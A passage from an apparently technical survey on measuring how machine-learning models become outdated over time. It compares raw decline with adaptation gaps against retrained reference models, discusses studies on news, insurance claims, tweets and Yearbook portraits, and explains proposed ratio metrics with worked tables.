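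The collections with a larger share of current documents also had larger gaps. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute this to the rapid recent growth of CustomNews and the scientific abstracts, which left more of each collection in the test period and so made it harder to predict the future from the past. An equally possible explanation is that a control trained on more current documents is a better reference model. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same growth increases both the recent text the old model lacks and the recent text the control is trained on. There are only three collections, and they also differ in subject and range in size from 0.72 to 396 gigabytes, so the figures do not show that the language of CustomNews changed more than twice as fast as that of WMT.

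The control also had an advantage over any model in use, because it was trained on documents up to the end of 2019. When it predicted an article from January 2018, it had already trained on other articles from that month and nearly two years of later news. For the early test months, the gap is therefore probably larger than the improvement that regular updating would have produced.

In a further experiment, the team compared only models that had seen no text from the test period, so the result does not depend on how much current text a control model was trained on. They kept the same 2018–2019 test documents and trained 11 models on equally large sets of older text. The most recent set ended in September 2017, and the others ended at six-month intervals back to September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the training data got older. This shows that older training data were worse for these documents,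 but it doesn't establish the best achievable score.

The pattern held for five earlier pairs of test years, and for German news, where the old model's perplexity was 15.23% above the control's. Increasing the old model to 448 million parameters lowered its perplexity by 5.5% overall, but its disadvantage still grew at about the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control predicted the news better.

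Comparisons on the same test data also showed where being out of date mattered. The old model fell behind the current one fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. In a reading-comprehension test on news articles from 2009, models trained on text up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of how well an answer matches the correct one. Each question came with its article, so the models could copy the answer from it. When models had to answer from memory who held various government offices in 2019, they did much worse the earlier their training data ended.

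Lazaridou and colleagues do not report this control for one of their more striking figures. They picked out 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were frequent in the test documents but absent or much rarer in the training data. The old model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, against 22 on all words. Some of that difference may not be due to the model's age, since rare words are hard for any model to predict. When the old model kept learning from the test documents as it went through them, its perplexity on the new words fell to 66, so at least that drop was avoidable.

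### A scan of health insurance claims

The same comparison can also give a yes-or-no answer to whether a model needs replacing. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, define temporal shift by whether last year's model is still as good as this year's. In the notation used here, with τ for the current year, a prediction task has shifted if

A(τ, τ) − A(τ − 1, τ) > 0

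where A is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5, instead of accuracy. The definition is a positive adaptation gap with a lag of one year. Ji and colleagues preferred it to comparing the two years' data distributions directly, partly because their records have over 15,000 features, too many to estimate how outcomes depend on all of them. They also wanted to detect only changes that affect how well a model works.

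The data came from an insurer whose patients lived mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures, the researchers trained a separate logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) for each year. Each model used the past 30 days of a patient's records to predict whether the outcome would occur in the next three months. They counted each outcome in each year as one task, which gave 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020.

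A small positive difference can arise by chance, so Ji and colleagues required each task to pass several checks. Each year's validation data had to include at least 25 patients with the outcome. Both models had to do better than guessing on their own year, and the current model had to be significantly better than the old one on the current year's validation data. The final test used patients that neither model had seen. If the two models are equally good, exchanging their predictions for some of the patients should make no systematic difference. Ji and colleagues did this at random 2,000 times and counted how often the resulting difference in AUC was larger than the observed one. They exchanged all of a patient's records together, because records from one patient resemble each other. They then corrected for the large number of tests, accepting a 5% rate of false discoveries, and ignored differences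 of 0.01 or less.

By this standard, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted medical care.

Ji and colleagues also tested for the raw decline, meaning whether last year's model did worse on this year's data than on last year's. This is the comparison that most benchmarks imply. The following table combines their counts, and its bottom-right number is the remainder of the 1,010 tasks.

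| | Current model better than old | No confirmed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Raw decline detected | 37 | 35 |
| No raw decline detected | 61 | 877 |

A hospital that retrained a model whenever its score fell would have retrained 72 times, and in 35 of those cases the new model would not have been measurably better. The hospital would also have missed 61 of the 98 tasks where retraining helped. Of the studies covered here, this one gives the most direct evidence of how often the raw decline is misleading, because it measured both the decline and the benefit of retraining on the same large set of tasks.

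Two results show the two kinds of mistake. The 2017 model for slow blood clotting did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but the 2018 model did no better on the 2018 patients. Ji and colleagues suggest that the fall was due to noise. The 2019 model for colonoscopies had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, but the 2020 model was clearly better still. Someone tracking only the old model's AUC would have missed the problem. The share of patients who had a colonoscopy had dropped from 1.2% to 0.8%, and the old model had not adjusted. The data had become easier while the model became more outdated, as in the circle example, where the labels became cleaner while the line turned.

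A confirmed gap can have different causes, such as a change in how results are recorded or a change in medical practice. Several of the shifts before 2020 concerned a measure of kidney function that laboratories can calculate with either of two formulas. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched formulas, and the database recorded the results under a different heading. An old model could correctly predict that a patient's kidney function would be low and still be marked wrong because the result appeared under the other heading. When Ji and colleagues combined the headings into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both scored about 0.91 on the 2018 patients. Other gaps came from changes in medical practice. Inpatient consultations among patients with heart failure fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019, after Medicare stopped paying for them.

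The paper also reports that in 93.0% of tasks, the old model was worse for some sub-population. To find these groups, Ji and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict which records would have a higher loss under the old model, then tested the difference within the selected group on held-out patients. The tree could use the outcome as well as the patient's features. Using held-out patients guards against groups that look different by chance. It does not rule out that the two models differ because they learned from different samples of patients. That difference would produce some group where the old model is worse even if nothing had changed. Ji and colleagues examined this for one outcome and found that models from different years differed more than models from two samples of the same year. The 93.0% is therefore weaker evidence of change than the 9.7%, although an average can hide a group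 for whom a model has become outdated.

The 9.7% could be too low for anyone who keeps a model longer than a year. A task where the old model loses 0.008 of AUC each year would never pass the 0.01 threshold, but if the losses added up, the model would be 0.04 behind after five years.

### The costs of the comparison

The comparison needs labelled examples from the current period for both training and testing. In medicine these arrive late, because nobody knows whether a patient will develop a condition within three months until the three months are over. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore only be used retrospectively. Examples used to train the current model also can't be used to test it, which is a problem when labels are scarce. Koh and colleagues had to use half of the wheat test photographs to train the mixed model, which left seven test images for one Australian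 session. The mixed model's accuracy on that session had a standard deviation of 13.8 points over three training runs.

The two training sets should also be the same size. More data usually make a better model, so a smaller current training set would understate the adaptation gap, and a larger one would overstate it. Koh and colleagues and Lazaridou and colleagues both kept the sizes equal by replacing old examples with new ones. This fairly tests how much the date of the data matters, but a developer updating a model can often add new examples while keeping the old ones, and may gain more by doing so. Training a second model also takes a lot of computing time when the models are large. Lazaridou and colleagues used about 186,000 hours on specialized chips for all their experiments, with models that were small even in 2021.

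A poor reference model is harder to notice, and it makes the adaptation gap look too small. Ji and colleagues required only an AUC above 0.5, which excludes models no better than guessing but still allows weak ones. On the five most common diagnoses, their logistic regressions averaged an AUC of 0.667. More complex models did about equally well, which suggests that the choice of model was not the main limit for those outcomes.

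In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) improved the satellite models in WILDS without changing the architecture or the data. They changed a few training settings, mainly by using fewer images per training step and a higher learning rate, which makes the adjustment at each step larger. Average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.3% on the old images and from 53.0% to 55.6% on the new ones. The raw decline was 6.7 points both before and after these changes, so it could not have revealed that the original model was poorly tuned.

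The adaptation gap is more sensitive because it compares two separately trained models. Irie and colleagues improved the old model but did not retrain the mixed model. Their old model trails the mixed model's original score of 57.4% by 1.8 points, while Koh and colleagues' old model trailed it by 4.4. If the same changes also raised the mixed model's score by 2.6 points, the gap would still be 4.4 points, but testing this would require tuning the mixed model with the same care.

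## Testing every training period against every later period

Each comparison so far has been between one old model and one current model. A train-by-test table repeats the comparison for every pair of periods. Changes in the difficulty of the test data affect comparisons along a row, where one model is tested on different periods, but mostly cancel out within a column, where every model is tested on the same period.

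Using many training periods also makes the conclusion less dependent on any one unusual period. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, trained classifiers on each year from 2014 to 2018 and tested them on the years that followed. Results varied substantially with the training year, an effect the study calls "temporal luck". It therefore averages each method's results over several training years.

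### Deterioration and adaptation scores

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, built such tables for four English tasks in which the correct answer does not depend on the date:

- named entity recognition: finding the names of people, places and organizations in tweets from 2014 to 2019
- truecasing: restoring capital letters in *New York Times* sentences from 1987 to 2004
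- sentiment classification: labelling Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018 as positive or negative
- domain classification: assigning *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2004 to one of eight domains, such as sports or business

They divided each dataset into six periods of equal size, lasting one year for the tweets and three years for the other datasets. They trained each model on the labelled examples from a single period, so all the training sets were the same size.

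Most of the models started from a language model pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Agarwal and Nenkova then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on the labelled examples. The table below shows their results on tweets with RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the true names that it finds.

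| Training year | Test: 2015 | Test: 2016 | Test: 2017 | Test: 2018 | Test: 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2015 | | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2016 | | | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2017 | | | | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| 2018 | | | | | 80.0 |

Agarwal and Nenkova summarize a table like this with two kinds of score. The deterioration score follows each model forward in time, and the adaptation score compares models on the same test period. With A(t, τ) now standing for F1,

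deterioration = (1/N) × Σ [A(t, τ + 1) − A(t, τ)]

adaptation = (1/N) × Σ [A(t + 1, τ) − A(t, τ)]

Each sum runs over all the neighbouring cells in the table. Six periods give ten differences of each kind, so N is 10. A negative deterioration score means models got worse over time, and a positive adaptation score means newer training data helped. A second version of each score compares each cell with a fixed anchor instead of its neighbour. For deterioration, the anchor is the model's score in its first test period, and for adaptation, it is the oldest model's score on the same test data.

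For the tweets, the deterioration score is +3.5, so the average model improved by 3.5 points a year. The adaptation score is +0.8. The improvement comes entirely from 2019, an easy test year in which every model's score rose by about 10 points. Without the 2019 column, the deterioration score falls to −0.7, while the adaptation score barely changes, at +0.9.

Agarwal and Nenkova use this collection to warn against relying on a single test year. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones. They caution that testing only on 2018 could greatly overstate the benefit of retraining. Longer tweets do not explain the jump in the table, because RoBERTa scored no higher on 2018 than on 2017. Models using GloVe, a set of word representations from 2014, gained only 1.4 to 3.0 points from 2018 to 2019, so how much easier the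 2019 tweets were depended heavily on the model.

### Testing whether the scores could be chance

Agarwal and Nenkova applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the ten differences behind a score to check whether the score could be due to chance. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. If there were no real trend, large differences would be about as likely to be negative as positive.

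A small effect can be significant in this test if it is consistent. On the tweets, the anchored adaptation score was only 1.4 points, but all ten differences were positive and the score was significant. The anchored deterioration score was larger, at 3.2 points, but three of the ten differences were negative and the score was not significant. RoBERTa's anchored adaptation score was significant on all four tasks. Its anchored deterioration score was significant on only two, and on one of those, sentiment, the models had improved.

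However, the ten differences in the anchored adaptation score all involve the oldest model, so they are not independent, which weakens the test. If the 2014 tweets happened to be a poor training set, all ten differences would be positive even if nothing had changed since. The score based on neighbouring years depends less on any one model, and it was not significant for the tweets. The test also ignores variation between training runs. Agarwal and Nenkova checked this separately with three runs of each model, and no significant score changed sign.

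### Splitting the changes in four tasks

Three cells are enough to separate difficulty from staleness over each dataset's full span: the oldest model's scores in the first and last test periods, and the newest model's score in the last period. The last three columns are calculated by subtraction, and a negative fall means a rise in score.

| Task (RoBERTa) | Oldest model, first test | Oldest model, last test | Newest model, last test | Fall | Difficulty change | Adaptation gap |
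|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truecasing | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Domain classification | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 6.0 | −2.4 | 8.4 |
| Entity recognition | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | −10.3 | −12.5 | 2.2 |
| Sentiment | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | −4.0 | −9.0 | 5.0 |

In truecasing, retraining would have recovered only 1.2 of the 3.1 points lost, and the other 1.9 came from harder data. In domain classification, the later articles were easier, so the fall of 6.0 points understates how far the old model was behind a newer one. In the other two tasks, the old model's score rose, but a newer model still scored higher.

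Agarwal and Nenkova trained the newest model on the period before the test, so it is not quite a reference model. They had only 2,000 tweets a year, too few to divide into training, validation and test sets, so they never tested a model on its own period. The difficulty change is still a fair comparison, because both of its scores come from models tested one period after training. But the gap is probably too small, because it leaves out whatever the newest model lost in that one period.

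The gap also depends on the model. On sentiment, the oldest GloVe model fell by 2.1 points, from 44.9 to 42.8, while the newest scored 64.7, a gap of 21.9 points. These scores are F1 for negative reviews only, which also tends to rise when negative reviews become more common. When Agarwal and Nenkova averaged F1 over both classes, the oldest model's score rose by 0.8 points instead of falling, and the gap was 11.8 points. In domain classification, the gap was 20.6 points for a network with no pretraining and 8.4 for RoBERTa.

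RoBERTa's gap may be smaller because its pretraining text overlapped in time with all four datasets. Even the "old" model had been pretrained on text from the later years, so its gap measures only how outdated the labelled examples were. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that the overlap explains their trends, partly because RoBERTa still deteriorated considerably in domain classification. Settling the question would require pretraining the same model on text from different periods.

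### The temporal degradation score

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues used the columns of the table to estimate how fast a model's performance declines. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on eight tasks involving tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. The training sets for each task were about the same size in every period, and each score was the average of five runs.

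Their temporal degradation score takes four steps to calculate:

1. For one test period τ, find the gap between the model trained on that period and each of the others, A(τ, τ) − A(t, τ).
2. Put a minus sign in front of the gap if the other model's training data are older than the test data, and leave it positive if they are newer.
3. Fit a straight line to these signed gaps, with the training period on the horizontal axis, and take the size of its slope.
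4. Average the slopes over all test periods.

Without the sign change in step 2, the gaps would form a V with its lowest point at the test period, and a straight line would fit them badly.

In the invented table from the first section, the models scored 82%, 88% and 84% on period 2. The signed gaps are therefore −6, 0 and 4 points, and their slope is 5. Periods 1 and 3 give slopes of 5 and 6. The temporal degradation score is the average of the three slopes, about 5.3 points for each period between training and test data.

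Luu and colleagues found scores ranging from 7.72 points a year for identifying a politician's party from a tweet to 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. The score was 5.46 for identifying a news article's publisher and 1.38 for summarizing news. For Yelp, the relation between the gap and distance in time was not statistically significant. Because step 3 ignores the direction of the slope, random variation alone would produce a score above zero. Part of the change in the political tweets was label shift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

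Luu and colleagues also report how models from the first and last periods score on both of those periods, which allows the same split as before. In the next table, the "forward" gap is the adaptation gap of the oldest model on the latest data, and the "backward" gap is how far the newest model trails the oldest on the earliest data. All the columns are calculated by subtraction.

| Task | Fall | Difficulty change | Forward gap | Backward gap |
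|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party | 43.0 | 13.4 | 29.6 | 45.6 |
| News publisher | 41.7 | 5.9 | 35.8 | 22.8 |
| Type of scientific term | 10.7 | −4.6 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| News summaries | 7.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| AI conference of a paper | 7.0 | −6.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 5.4 | −0.3 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Framing of a news article | 1.0 | −6.4 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Yelp rating | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

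In four of the eight tasks the later data were easier, so the old model had fallen further behind than its own scores suggest. For the framing of news articles, its score dropped by only one point while the gap was 7.4. News summaries show the opposite pattern, with harder data accounting for most of the fall. (Summaries have their own measure, ROUGE-L, based on overlap with a human-written summary.)

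Luu and colleagues' name classification task uses the same collection of tweets as Agarwal and Nenkova's entity recognition task. Agarwal and Nenkova's model had to find the names as well as classify them, and the later tweets appeared 12.5 points easier. Luu and colleagues' model only had to classify names already marked in the text, and difficulty hardly changed. The two teams used different language models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that difficulty depends on the task as well as the tweets.

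### Whether to fix the test period

Luu and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, kept the test period fixed so that differences in test difficulty would not affect the comparison. Agarwal and Nenkova object that a study with one fixed test period cannot support any conclusion about deterioration, because it never measures the same model at two different times. They add that the chosen period might be unusual.

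The second complaint does not apply to Luu and colleagues, who average over several test periods. The first is correct, but it concerns a different question. A newspaper that uses a classifier to sort its articles might want to know whether it will make more mistakes in a few years than it does now. That depends on the row, and it doesn't matter to the newspaper's readers whether the extra mistakes come from an outdated model or from harder articles. The newspaper might also want to know whether retraining would reduce the mistakes, which depends on the column. In Agarwal and Nenkova's domain classification, the model lost 6.0 points without retraining and gained at least 8.4 points with it.

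The confusion arises when a study uses one measurement to answer the other question. Agarwal and Nenkova's finding that deterioration "is not necessarily a concern" on some tasks is accurate about scores. But their adaptation scores show that newer training data still helped, so the finding is not evidence that the models stayed up to date.

### What a column comparison leaves in

A column comparison controls for the difficulty of the test data but not for the quality of the training data. If the later training set has cleaner labels or more varied examples, the model trained on it will do better on every test period, making the forward gap too large as a measure of staleness and the backward gap too small.

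A rough correction is possible when the table covers both directions. Suppose each score equals the quality of the training set, minus the difficulty of the test set, minus a penalty for the time between them. The forward gap is then the penalty plus the later training set's advantage in quality, and the backward gap is the penalty minus that advantage, so averaging the two gaps leaves only the penalty. For politicians' tweets, the average is 37.6 points over five years, or 7.5 a year, close to the temporal degradation score of 7.72, which also combines both directions. Under the same assumption, the 2020 tweets were 8 points worse as training data than the 2015 tweets, but it is doubtful that these effects simply add when both models scored below 50 on the other year's tweets.

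A developer who used the score to plan retraining would overestimate how far the 2015 model had fallen behind. At 7.72 points a year, it would be 38.6 points behind after five years, but it was 29.6 points behind on the 2020 tweets. The score measures the average loss from mismatched training and test dates, while the forward gap measures how much the developer would gain by replacing that particular model.

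A much larger table has recently become available for language models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained models with 411 million parameters on each single year of three collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They tested every model on every year, forwards and backwards. With L(s, t) for the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, they calculated

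excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Excess loss is the adaptation gap measured in loss instead of accuracy. It is used because some years are harder to predict than others. In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the training year and the test year. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year than when it came after.

Thomas and colleagues consider this asymmetry natural, since time runs in one direction. Five of Luu and colleagues' eight tasks also have a larger forward gap than backward gap. Better training text in later years would produce the same asymmetry, but Thomas and colleagues found that the quality ratings used to filter two of the collections stayed nearly constant over time. They also note that some of the change in the text came from how it was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections,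 widened its coverage, and the number of different sites at least doubled. A model from 2016 therefore fell behind partly because the archive began to include other kinds of site.

### The drift matrices of 2026

Holzinger and Colletti published train-by-test tables, which they call drift matrices, for three datasets. The tables cover 104 yearly periods for Yearbook, 20 half-years of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and 26 years of research preprints from 2000 to 2025. Unlike in the studies above, they trained each model on all the data up to a cutoff, as a developer who keeps old examples would. Later models therefore had more training data as well as more recent data, and comparing models within a column would combine both advantages.

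Their main summary is the decay score described in the first section, which is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the cells to its right. The score does not compare models within a column, and its two averages weight the test periods differently. In a complete Yearbook table, each year appears once on the diagonal. To the right of the diagonal, the last year appears 103 times, once for every earlier model, and the second year appears only once. The last year therefore has twice as much weight in the second average as in the first. If later years are harder, the second average will be lower even when no model is out of date.

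In the invented table, the diagonal scores are 90%, 88% and 84%, and the decay is 10 points. If every old model had matched the reference model on each later period, the three cells to the right of the diagonal would be 88%, 84% and 84%, and the decay would still be 2 points. The other 8 points are the average of the three adaptation gaps (6, 12 and 6).

This seems to have happened in the preprint results. Models assigned papers to seven subject categories and were scored by the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the categories. One recurrent network (a model that reads text word by word) trained on papers up to 2016 scored 98.8% on papers from 2016 and averaged 96.6% on later years, a decay of 2.2 points. The same type of network trained on papers up to 2024 scored 96.5% on papers from 2024, no better than the older model's average on later years, despite eight more years of training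 data. Most of the decay could therefore be due to later papers being harder to classify, but confirming this would require the older model's score on 2024 alone. One possible cause of the added difficulty is that three of the seven categories, machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision, overlap in subject.

On Yearbook, changes in difficulty sometimes raised accuracy on later years. Of the 21 models trained on portraits up to 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978. The largest convolutional network, CNN-L, scored 85.9% on 1978 and averaged 91.4% on later years. When trained on portraits up to 1944, the same network scored 97.1% on that year and averaged 80.2% on later years. The 1978 portraits were probably hard to classify, since a model trained up to 1978 is unlikely to suit later portraits better than those from 1978.

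Holzinger and Colletti also plot forgetting curves, which show average accuracy at each distance in time from the training cutoff. They state that averaging over cutoffs separates the effect of temporal distance from the difficulty of any single period. Averaging does reduce the influence of one unusual year, but it cannot remove a trend in difficulty, because as the distance grows, only the latest test periods remain in the average. In the invented table with perfectly adapted models, the curve would fall from 87.3% to 86% and then 84%, although no model had become outdated.

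Different distances on the curve also include different models. The longest distances on Yearbook include only the models with the earliest cutoffs, which had very few portraits to learn from. CNN-L trained on 1905 alone scored 50% on that same year, no better than guessing. Holzinger and Colletti observe that every model's curve ends near chance at the longest distances. Forgetting cannot explain this for the earliest models, at least, because they had never learned the task.

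### Points lost and the share of accuracy kept

Holzinger and Colletti conclude from the decay scores that the models with the highest accuracy on their own period degrade fastest. This conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. On a two-way choice, a model that starts at 69% can lose only 19 points before it is guessing, while one that starts at 93% can lose 43. The share of its above-chance accuracy that each model kept is its accuracy in later years minus 50 points, divided by its accuracy on its own period minus 50 points. The ranks in the table are out of 21, with 1 the most stable.

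| Yearbook model | Accuracy on later years | Points lost | Rank by points | Share kept | Rank by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-S | 62.3% | 7.1 | 1 | 64% | 10 |
| DINOv3-S | 57.9% | 7.9 | 2 | 50% | 21 |
| CNN-L | 79.0% | 13.7 | 19 | 68% | 2 |

MLP-S, the small network with no built-in assumptions about images, kept a smaller share of its accuracy above chance than CNN-L did, so the order of the two reverses. Their shares differ by only 4 percentage points, and Holzinger and Colletti ran no significance tests. The reversal is clearer for DINOv3-S, a pretrained image model to which they added only a simple classifier. It ranks second by points lost and last by share kept.

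These shares resemble the chance-corrected ratio, but they compare averages over different test years, so difficulty can affect them just as it affects the decay score. They still show that the ranking by points doesn't reliably indicate which kinds of models age well. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that the smallest networks in three of the four families lost fewer points than the larger ones, so some of the apparent differences between designs may be due to size.

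Whichever measure is used, the most stable model may not be the best one to deploy. CNN-L was almost 17 points more accurate than MLP-S on later portraits. On the Amazon reviews, where models predicted a star rating from the text, the pretrained model DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest increase in error over time. Its mean squared error rose by 0.043 and was 0.849 on later reviews. A small Transformer's error rose by 0.090 but was 0.776 on later reviews, so it still predicted those ratings better.

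## The 2026 metrics that divide by a retrained model's accuracy

Dividing a model's accuracy on later data by its accuracy on its own period still mixes the model's staleness with the difficulty of the data. Iovine and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, proposed dividing instead by the accuracy of a model trained on the later period. They presented four measures based on this idea in January 2026, at an event on streaming and continual learning at the AAAI conference in Singapore. Luu and colleagues had already used a time-matched reference model in 2021, but they subtracted the old model's score from the reference model's score. The raw difference that the Milan team criticizes is still in use. The decay score that Holzinger and Colletti published six months after the Milan measures does not divide by a retrained model's accuracy.

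### Adaptation lag and intrinsic difficulty

Iovine and colleagues argue that the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy combines two factors. Adaptation lag is a model's failure or slowness to adjust to changes over time. Intrinsic difficulty comes from the later data, which may be noisier or have classes that are harder to separate, so that even a well-adapted model scores lower. They consider adaptation lag well recognized and intrinsic difficulty largely underestimated, and they ask how to tell the two apart quantitatively. They also object that a single gap doesn't show when accuracy fell. Two models could have the same gap even if one loses accuracy at once and never recovers while the other adapts quickly.

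Iovine and colleagues illustrate this with maps of the Yearbook portraits, one for each ten-year interval. A neural network turns each portrait into a list of numbers, called features, and a method called UMAP places portraits with similar features close together on a flat map. In the map for 1955 to 1964, the male and female portraits form largely separate clusters. In later decades the clusters increasingly overlap. Iovine and colleagues suggest that the portraits became more diverse, as previously uncommon facial traits and styles appeared more often. They conclude that the classes themselves became less separable.

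The maps fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the overlap also depends on the network that produced the features, and the paper does not identify that network. A network trained on 1950s portraits, for example, might rely heavily on hair length. Its features for men and women would then overlap in the 1970s, even if a network trained on 1970s portraits could separate the two. Reducing the features to two dimensions can also hide differences that a classifier could use. The accuracy of models trained and tested on the same decade would be more direct evidence, and the team's measures use such scores.

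### The Temporal Transfer Ratio

The basic measure is the Temporal Transfer Ratio (TTR), the old model's accuracy on period τ divided by the reference model's accuracy on the same period:

TTR(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

TTR is the plain ratio from the circle example, with no correction for guessing. Subtracting it from 1 gives the adaptation gap divided by the reference model's accuracy. If the old model is more accurate than the reference model, Iovine and colleagues clip the ratio to 1.

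They call the reference model an "oracle" and describe its accuracy as the maximum achievable under ideal adaptation. But that accuracy is one trained model's score, which can be lower than the maximum.

The following table gives invented scores for five periods. It omits tests on data older than the training period, which none of the measures use.

| Training period | Test: 1 | Test: 2 | Test: 3 | Test: 4 | Test: 5 |
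|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 84% | 76% | 77% | 68% |
| 2 | | 90% | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | | | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| 4 | | | | 85% | 82% |
| 5 | | | | | 80% |

The diagonal shows that a current model could reach 90% in each of the first three periods, but only 85% in period 4 and 80% in period 5. Dividing every score by the diagonal score in its column gives the TTRs:

| Training period | Test: 1 | Test: 2 | Test: 3 | Test: 4 | Test: 5 |
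|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 2 | | 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 3 | | | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | | | | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | | | | | 1 |

For example, the period-1 model's ratio in period 3 is 76 / 90 = 0.84. Clipping changes only the period-4 model's ratio in period 5, which would otherwise be 82 / 80 = 1.03.

Iovine and colleagues apply the ratio to updating learners as well as to models trained on a single period. For an updating learner, A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a snapshot that has learned from the data up to period t and then stops learning. The ratio measures how well that snapshot holds up later, not how quickly the learner would have responded to the data that arrived after t.

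### The Temporal Adaptation Score

The Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS) summarizes how a model does over the next n periods. It is the model's average accuracy in those periods divided by the average accuracy of the reference models for the same periods:

TAS(t) = [(1/n) × Σₖ A(t, t + k)] / [(1/n) × Σₖ A(t + k, t + k)], where k runs from 1 to n.

The numerator comes from one row of the accuracy table and the denominator from the diagonal. Comparing the period-1 and period-3 models with n = 2 shows the effect of the division, because both score 90% on their own period, 84% one period later and 76% two periods later.

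| | Period-1 model | Period-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in the next two periods | 80% | 80% |
| Average raw decline | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average reference accuracy in the same periods | 90% | 82.5% |
| Average difficulty change | 0 points | 7.5 points |
| Average adaptation gap | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Temporal Adaptation Score | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The two models would look equally robust on a benchmark that reported only in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. But the period-1 model, with a score of 0.89, fell well below the achievable accuracy, while the period-3 model, with a score of 0.97, stayed close to it on harder data.

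Iovine and colleagues describe the TAS as derived from averaged TTRs, but their formula divides one average by another. This is equivalent to a weighted average of the unclipped TTRs, in which each period's weight is proportional to its reference accuracy:

TAS(t) = Σₖ wₖ × TTR(t, t + k), where wₖ = A(t + k, t + k) / Σⱼ A(t + j, t + j)

Easier periods therefore count slightly more. For the period-3 model, the formula gives 0.970 and a simple average of the two TTRs gives 0.969.

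The order of clipping can matter more, because clipping only the final score lets an unusually good period make up for a bad one. The paper states that the TAS uses the same clipping as the TTR, but not whether to clip each period's ratio or only the final score. Suppose an old model scores 95% in one period and 65% in another, while the reference models score 80% in both. Both averages are 80%, so clipping only the final score gives a perfect 1. Clipping each period first turns the ratios of 1.19 and 0.81 into 1 and 0.81, for an average of 0.91.

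### The Stability Horizon

The Stability Horizon (SH) converts the TTRs into a length of time. The developer chooses a tolerance δ, the smallest acceptable share of the reference model's accuracy, and finds the largest distance h at which the old model still meets it:

SH(t) = the largest h ≥ 0 for which TTR(t, t + h) ≥ δ

With a tolerance of 0.9, a loss of up to 10% of the reference accuracy is acceptable. The period-1 model's TTRs at distances of one to four periods are 0.93, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.85. Its Stability Horizon is three periods, the largest distance with a TTR of at least 0.9.

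Iovine and colleagues describe this measure as how long a model remains reliable before its performance drops below an acceptable level. By that description the answer would be 1, because the ratio had dropped to 0.84 after two periods. The formula gives 3 because it takes the last acceptable period, even if earlier ones failed. The description and the formula agree whenever the ratio stays below the tolerance once it falls below it.

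The horizon also depends heavily on the tolerance δ. The period-1 model has a horizon of 0 periods at δ = 0.95, 3 at 0.9 and 4 at 0.85. The models from periods 2, 3 and 4 are still above 0.9 in the table's last period, so their horizons of 3, 2 and 1 periods are lower limits.

The tolerance is a share of the achievable accuracy, so the minimum acceptable accuracy falls as the data gets harder. At δ = 0.9, an old model must reach 81% in period 3 but only 72% in period 5. The period-3 model scores 76% in period 5, so it passes. A hospital that needed 85% accuracy for patient safety still could not use it, and retraining would not be enough, since the reference model scores only 80%. The hospital would need better inputs, cleaner labels or another kind of model.

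### The Drift Horizon

The Drift Horizon (DH) is the time until a model's accuracy has moved noticeably away from where it started. At each distance h, the calculation takes the absolute difference between the model's current accuracy and its accuracy on its own period, subtracts a small tolerance ε for random variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero:

S₀ = 0

Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

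The Drift Horizon is the first h at which Sₕ exceeds a threshold λ. With ε = 2 points and λ = 15 points, the calculation for the period-1 model is:

| Distance h | Accuracy | Difference from 90% | Minus ε | Running total Sₕ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
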